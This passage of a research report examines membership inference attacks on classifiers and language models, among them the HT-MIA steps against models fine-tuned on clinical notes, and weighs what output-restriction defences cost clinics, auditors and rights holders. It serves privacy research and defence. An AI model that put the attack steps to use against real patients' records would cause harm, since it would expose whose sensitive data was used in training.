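This is much firmer evidence of memorisation than the results on WikiMIA-25, but it comes from thousands of texts taken together. The figures for individual texts are noisy, so the trend is clear only over many examples. The test also requires the complete training order, which an outsider does not have. It is therefore weak evidence of whether an attacker could identify one person's document.

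Withholding log-probabilities would not necessarily prevent the test. Kuditipudi and colleagues note that a developer who sees only the suspect model's predicted tokens can estimate the probabilities from those tokens. Errors in individual estimates matter less when the test combines many texts.

### Fine-tuned models leak more about single records

Researchers can test individual records more cleanly with fine-tuning, because they can split one dataset at random and train on half of it. In *What Hard Tokens Reveal*, Jawad, Xiao and Wu (2026) did this with Wikipedia articles, film reviews and two collections of clinical notes. Members and non-members then differ only by chance, so a classifier that never queries the model should do no better than guessing.

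Their attack, HT-MIA, compares the fine-tuned model with the public model it started from:

1. Run the text through both models and note the probability each gives to every actual next token.
2. Select the tokens to which the fine-tuned model gives the lowest probabilities.
3. Calculate the share of these tokens that the fine-tuned model finds more probable than the public model does.
4. Call the text a member if the share is above a threshold.

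Fine-tuning makes a model better at predicting common medical phrases whether or not it has seen a particular note, so higher probabilities for surprising words are better evidence that it has memorised the note. The table shows the results on the two clinical collections.

| Model | Clinical Notes: AUC | Members identified at 1% false positives | Asclepius: AUC | Members identified at 1% false positives |
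|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 1 billion parameters | 86.6% | 42.5% | 73.5% | 8.2% |
| Qwen, 0.6 billion | 88.4% | 38.4% | 73.1% | 4.8% |
| GPT-2 | 69.8% | 5.2% | 56.8% | 1.8% |

The 42.5% figure is far more worrying than the similar average for the commercial models because it was measured at a fifth of the false-positive rate and on a random split. Even the plain average log-probability identified 31.5% of members on the same Llama model. A hospital that fine-tunes a small model on its own notes therefore has reason to care about what its interface returns. Because the results differed so much between the two collections, the hospital would have to test its own model.

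HT-MIA needs the probability of every actual token, so it cannot run directly against a service that returns only text, or even one that returns 20 candidates. Sampling is a poor way to estimate the probabilities of the tokens that matter most to this attack. Suppose fine-tuning raises the probability of a rare word from 0.01 to 0.02. An attacker who has the public model can calculate the first figure exactly but has to estimate the second by counting how often the word appears in samples. For that one word, the attacker would need nearly 800 samples for the difference to equal two standard errors.

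An attacker could take fewer samples of each word and combine the evidence from many words, as WPMIA does, but Jawad and colleagues did not test this. Withholding probabilities may thus protect a fine-tuned model better than the results on pretrained models suggest, especially if the operator also limits queries. So far, the evidence for this is a calculation about rare words rather than a failed attack.

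## What the measures cost legitimate users

Withholding token probabilities, or rounding or adding noise to a classifier's scores, affects everyone who uses the service. Research on these defences mostly reports the harm to users as lost accuracy, which counts only how often the top label is wrong. But many customers also use the scores to trigger an action at a threshold, send doubtful cases to a person, rank the alternatives or combine several models.

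### A clinic's decision

Suppose a clinic uses a model to decide who needs a follow-up test, and considers a missed case four times as bad as an unnecessary test. If p is the probability of disease, the expected harm is 4p without the test and 1 − p with it. The clinic should therefore test whenever p is above 20%.

For one patient, the model's true scores are 0.70 for healthy and 0.30 for ill. The clinic should order the test, although the top label is "healthy".

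| What the service returns | Healthy | Ill | Score distortion | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True scores | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0 | Test |
| Label only | "healthy" | – | – | Clinic cannot apply its rule |
| Scores rounded to one digit | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 | Test |
| Scores at temperature 5 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 0.32 | Test, but nearly everyone gets one |
| Label-preserving change | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.30 | No test |

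The label is "healthy" in every row, so label loss is zero throughout.

A two-class label in effect applies a threshold of 50%. If the clinic took "healthy" to mean "no test", then among 100 patients like this one it would miss 30 cases and avoid 70 unnecessary tests. By the clinic's own weights, the total harm would be 120, compared with 70 if it tested all of them.

Rounding scores to one decimal place does no harm in some uses, but it can when a clinic compares a patient's risk with a threshold. A returned score of 0.2 can stand for any risk from 0.15 to 0.25, so if the threshold lies within that range, the clinic can't tell which side of it the patient is on.

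Temperature scaling leads to the right decision for this patient but the wrong one for many others. The 20% threshold, applied to the scaled scores, corresponds to a true risk of about 0.1%, so a patient with a true risk of 1% would score 29% and be sent for a test. A clinic that knows the temperature can raise its threshold to 43% and make the same decisions as before, but an attacker who knows the temperature can also undo the scaling.

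The last change reverses the decision, even though it distorts the scores slightly less than temperature scaling does. Jia and colleagues limited how far MemGuard can move the scores because customers get more information from scores than from the label alone. But a small movement across a threshold can matter more than a large one elsewhere.

Random noise makes the decision depend partly on chance. With Laplace noise of scale 0.5 on each logit, one of the strengths tested on safety classifiers, this patient would miss the test about 26% of the time. Taking the label from the original logits would not help, because the clinic's rule depends on the score.

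Returning only the highest scores loses no information when there are two classes, since the user can subtract the top score from 1 to get the other. With more classes, this restriction can hide a rare but dangerous diagnosis. Suppose a model gives flu 0.60, a cold 0.20, sinusitis 0.11, meningitis 0.06 and everything else 0.03, but returns only the top three scores. A doctor who investigates meningitis whenever its probability exceeds 0.05 would know only that it is between 0 and 0.09, and couldn't tell whether to investigate.

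Receiving only labels causes a similar problem for customers who combine models. If the first model's true score for the clinic's patient were 0.30 and a second model's were 0.12, the average would be 0.21, just enough for a test. With labels alone, the clinic would have two votes for "healthy".

The operator could apply the 20% threshold itself and return only "test" or "no test". This would preserve the clinic's decision without releasing a score, although label-only attacks would still work on the new label. The operator would have to fix the threshold, because a customer who could choose it could halve the score's possible range with each query and find the score to within one percentage point after seven queries.

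### Whether a score means what it says

The clinic's rule works only if the scores are calibrated, which means that events given a probability of 80% happen 80% of the time. To measure this, researchers sort predictions into groups by confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error, as *Diffence* (2023) defines it, is the sum over all groups of

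share of predictions in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|.

For example, suppose a model makes 60 predictions with an average confidence of 0.90 and gets 45 of them (75%) right. It makes another 40 with an average confidence of 0.60 and gets 22 of them (55%) right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.15 and 0.05, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 0.15 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.11.

Flattening the scores can greatly increase calibration error. A temperature of 10 doubled it for Hintersdorf and colleagues' dog classifier, while their separate measure of overconfidence fell from 21% to zero. The classifier had gone from overconfident to severely underconfident, with an average top score of only about 9% even though it was right about 60% of the time.

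*Diffence* compares several defences on three collections of photographs. HAMP raised the average calibration error by 222%, from 0.139 to about 0.45, which made the scores much less useful to customers as measures of confidence. It gave the people in the training data almost no protection, lowering the AUC of the best attack only from 79.1% to 79.0%. HAMP protected far better in its original tests, and the paper attributes the difference to HAMP's sensitivity to its settings, which the researchers had chosen for this comparison to keep test accuracy high.

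The paper's own defence changes the customer's image instead of the scores. An image generator makes 30 slightly different versions of the image. The service discards any that would change the label and returns the model's prediction for one of the rest, so the customer gets unaltered scores for a nearly identical image. The calibration error stayed between 0.126 and 0.142, while the AUC of the best attack fell to between 68% and 71%. A defence can therefore reduce leakage without ruining calibration, though this one needs 30 generated versions per query and does not address label-only attacks.

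A low calibration error doesn't guarantee useful scores. If 10% of patients have a disease, a service that gave every patient a 10% risk would be perfectly calibrated but wouldn't help a doctor decide whom to test. The usual measure of calibration error also uses only the top score for each patient, so it wouldn't reflect the harm to a doctor if the service withheld a lower score, such as the one for meningitis.

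### Does better calibration expose members?

Customers want calibrated scores, but Hintersdorf and colleagues argue that calibration makes membership inference easier. Ordinary neural networks often give high confidence scores to records that weren't in their training data, which makes these non-members look like members. Calibration lowers those scores, so an attacker can more easily tell the two groups apart.

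*On the Impact of Uncertainty and Calibration on Likelihood-Ratio Membership Inference Attacks* (2024) claims that overconfidence makes attacks easier, but it measures the overconfidence of models trained on the record in question. This is compatible with the seemingly opposite claim above, because an attacker exploits the difference in confidence between members and non-members. Overconfidence in members widens that difference, while overconfidence in non-members narrows it.

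The results for the dog classifier show that calibration and leakage don't always rise together.

| Version of the model | Test accuracy | Calibration error | AUC of top-score attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 59.7% | 25.1% | 78.1% |
| Label smoothing | 64.7% | 5.8% | 85.6% |
| Laplace approximation | 59.6% | 5.6% | 78.2% |
| L2 regularisation | 48.2% | 11.9% | 61.8% |
| Temperature 10 | 59.7% | 51.0% | 69.8% |

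Label smoothing trains the model towards a target slightly below 1 for the correct class. It improved accuracy and calibration but made the attack considerably stronger. (HAMP's much softer targets had the opposite effect on the shopping data.) The Laplace approximation, which accounts for uncertainty in the parameters of the model's last layer, improved calibration just as much and left the attack's AUC unchanged. Regularisation reduced the calibration error and the leak but also greatly reduced accuracy.

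Hintersdorf and colleagues describe a general trade-off between calibration and protection against membership inference, but their data don't show that it always holds. Better calibrated scores don't necessarily expose more members, so an operator who wants to offer them has to test whether the chosen method does.

### Sending doubtful cases to a person

In selective prediction, a system acts on a model's answer only when the model is confident enough, and otherwise leaves the decision to a person. *AUC-based Selective Classification* (2022) credits the usual version, a confidence score with a minimum threshold, to Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017). *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives two measures of how well it works: coverage, the share of cases the model handles, and selective risk, its error rate on those cases.

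When a model returns only labels, users can't tell which predictions it is least confident about, so they can't pick those out for human review. Suppose a model reads 1,000 scans and makes 70 mistakes, but only 16 of them are among the 800 scans about which it is most confident. If a hospital sends the other 200 to a radiologist, the model handles 80% of the scans (its coverage) with an error rate of 2% (its selective risk), compared with 7% if it handled everything.

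When a hospital uses a model's confidence scores to decide which cases to refer, the order of the cases often matters more than the exact scores. With two classes, temperature scaling keeps that order, so a hospital that always refers the least confident 20% still refers the same cases. A hospital that refers every case below 0.90 would refer almost all of them, because at a temperature of 5 a case needs an original score of 0.99998 to be returned as 0.90. With more than two classes, scaling can also change the order, so the hospital may refer the wrong cases.

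Rounding to one digit removes distinctions among the most confident predictions. A returned score of 1.0 can mean anything from 0.95 upwards. If the unrounded scores are calibrated, a user who sees 1.0 can't tell whether the prediction has a 1 in 20 or a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong.

The top score returned by HAMP's interface part does not depend on the customer's record, so customers cannot use it to pick out the more reliable predictions. HAMP's shopping model was 81% accurate, and a customer who kept the half of its predictions with the highest top scores would still expect about 19% of them to be wrong.

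### When a language model gives no probabilities

When a language model doesn't return token probabilities, customers can ask it to state how confident it is. *Llamas Know What GPTs Don't Show* (2023) tested how well stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The measure was again AUC, here the chance that a random correct answer gets a higher confidence than a random wrong one. GPT-4's stated confidence had an average AUC of 65%, while the token probabilities of Llama 2 70B, a weaker model, reached 74%.

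The nine points come from models other than GPT-4, so they do not measure exactly what GPT-4's customers lost. But in the two models where the researchers could compare both methods, probabilities consistently did better than stated confidence. The models tested are also three years old, and newer ones may judge their own answers better.

As a partial remedy, the paper suggests that a customer take the first model's answer and use the probabilities of a second, open model as the measure of confidence, although this means running two models. This worked better than the first model's stated confidence for every model tested, and even the fairly small Llama 2 13B gave comparable or better results as the second model.

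Users can also estimate the model's confidence by repeating a question and seeing how often the answer changes. An attacker can estimate the hidden probabilities the same way, but pays for repeats only on the few texts they care about, while a customer who needs a confidence estimate for every answer pays for them every time.

### Auditors and rights holders

Some people run membership inference for legitimate reasons. A privacy auditor wants to know how much a model leaks, and a photographer or publisher may suspect that a company trained on their work without permission. They need the same scores as an attacker and use them in the same calculations.

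Melis, Grange and colleagues (2025), in *PrivacyGuard*, describe an auditing toolkit from Meta that includes LiRA and other attacks. It converts an attack's success into a lower limit on the model's privacy parameter ε. Leaving aside δ, the attack shows that

ε ≥ log(true-positive rate / false-positive rate).

In a demonstration on CIFAR-10, seven of eight trained models served as shadow models for an attack on the eighth. At the threshold that identified 1% of members, the reported ε was up to 2.37, meaning the attack flagged members up to 11 times as often as non-members.

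An auditor could not easily run LiRA through a filtered interface. If the service rounds scores to one digit, every score of 0.95 or more becomes 1.0, which LiRA rescales to infinity. If the service returns only labels, the auditor would have to use a label-only attack, which may need thousands of queries per record. A weaker attack gives a lower estimate of ε, so the model looks safer than it is.

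Limited or noisy outputs make auditing harder mostly for outsiders. The operator's own auditors can use the unfiltered scores, but an independent researcher usually sees only what customers see. If the published evidence on leakage comes mainly from the operator, outsiders have little means of checking it.

Rights holders may lose less from these measures than it first appears, because membership inference often gives them weak evidence even with full scores. Hintersdorf and colleagues considered whether it could serve as evidence of data abuse in court. Their attacks on CIFAR-10 classifiers wrongly identified more than a third of the photographs in STL-10, a separate collection with similar content, as training data. These simple attacks ignore how difficult each record is, and LiRA produces far fewer false positives. With language models, rights holders also need comparison texts that were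 left out of the training data by chance. Such texts are hard to find, and access to token probabilities does not solve that problem.

### Should some users see more than others?

An operator could give different users different amounts of detail. The public might get only labels, identified customers might get rounded scores with a query limit, and approved auditors might get full scores under a contract. *ATLAS* (2020), a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems and ways to counter them, covers some of the measures this would require. Its publisher, the US non-profit research organisation MITRE, recommends that operators verify users' identities, monitor their queries and set limits for each user.

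Such tiers can be justified because users differ in what they need and in the risk they pose. The clinic needs probabilities, but a visitor to a public demonstration page probably doesn't. A customer who has signed a contract also risks consequences for misusing the scores, and the operator could check its logs afterwards to see who asked about whom. A single rule would either deny the clinic its scores or give them to every anonymous visitor.

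However, knowing who users are does not reliably show what they intend. An insurer could be a paying customer with a good reason to use a medical model and also have a motive to find out who was in the model's training data. In the simplest attacks, the attacker submits a person's record once, as an ordinary customer would, so the logs may contain nothing suspicious. MITRE also warns that attackers may spread requests over several accounts or use stolen credentials.

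The people in the training data are only as well protected as the least restricted tier allows. If 50 companies receive full scores, one careless or dishonest employee at any of them can undo the public tier's protection. A differential-privacy guarantee has the same limitation, because its budget has to cover the answers to all tiers together.

An operator that decides who counts as an auditor also has a conflict of interest, because it would prefer to refuse applicants such as a publisher preparing to sue it. An independent body could approve auditors instead, or the operator could run an auditor's tests and release only the overall result. Releasing only the overall result reveals much less about individual records, but the auditor has to trust that the operator ran the tests on the model that customers use.

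Tiered access seems most defensible when the trusted customers are few and clearly need scores. It is much weaker as a way to let critics examine an unwilling company.

### What official guidance tells operators

MITRE revised its entry on restricting model outputs, "Predictive AI Output Obfuscation", in July 2026. The entry recommends returning only what the application requires, which may mean withholding scores or reducing their precision. Its stated purpose is to make it harder to copy a model or craft inputs that fool it, but MITRE also lists the measure as a defence against membership inference. For that use, it suggests showing fewer results, using broader classes, reducing numerical precision and applying randomised smoothing, which averages predictions over noisy copies of the input.

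The entry mentions none of the limits found in experiments. In the 2017 tests, showing fewer scores or rounding them barely weakened the attack. Broader classes may help more, since the attack was far weaker on models trained on shopping data with two classes than on those with 100. But Shokri and colleagues trained those models separately, and merging the classes of an already trained model may not have the same effect.

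Elsewhere in the catalogue, MITRE warns that query limits may not stop attacks that need few requests, and it advises operators who clean up suspicious inputs to test the method against attackers who know about it. Both warnings apply equally to restricted outputs.

The UK Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, says in *How should we assess security and data minimisation in AI* that operators could reduce the risk of membership inference by withholding confidence information where attackers can exploit it. It adds that operators must balance this against genuine users' need to know whether to rely on the output. *Information security and integrity*, part of the ICO's audit toolkit, asks organisations that process biometric data, such as facial images, to consider whether users need confidence information at all.

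The ICO also notes that membership reveals little if the records come from the general population, but a great deal if they come from patients with dementia or HIV. It warns that models can leak without overfitting and suggests monitoring and limiting queries. It does not explain that an attacker can infer membership from labels alone, so a reader could overestimate what withholding confidence scores achieves. The ICO's *About this guidance* says that the document is not a statutory code and that organisations face no penalty for ignoring its good-practice advice if they comply with the law in another way.

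NIST's taxonomy of adversarial machine learning (2025) comes closest to the experimental evidence. It notes that label-only attacks exist. Its section on mitigations for privacy attacks recommends differential privacy, together with audits that measure the actual leakage, and does not recommend restricting outputs against membership inference. It mentions query limits and the detection of suspicious queries only as defences against attempts to copy a model, and warns that determined attackers can get round them.

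NIST also acknowledges that its preferred solution, differential privacy, makes models less accurate at strict settings, so organisations often choose loose ones. It cites the 2020 US census, which used an ε of 19.61. At that value, the formal cap on an attacker's accuracy is above 99.999999%. An operator who follows NIST's advice therefore still has to decide how much model accuracy to give up for a meaningful guarantee.
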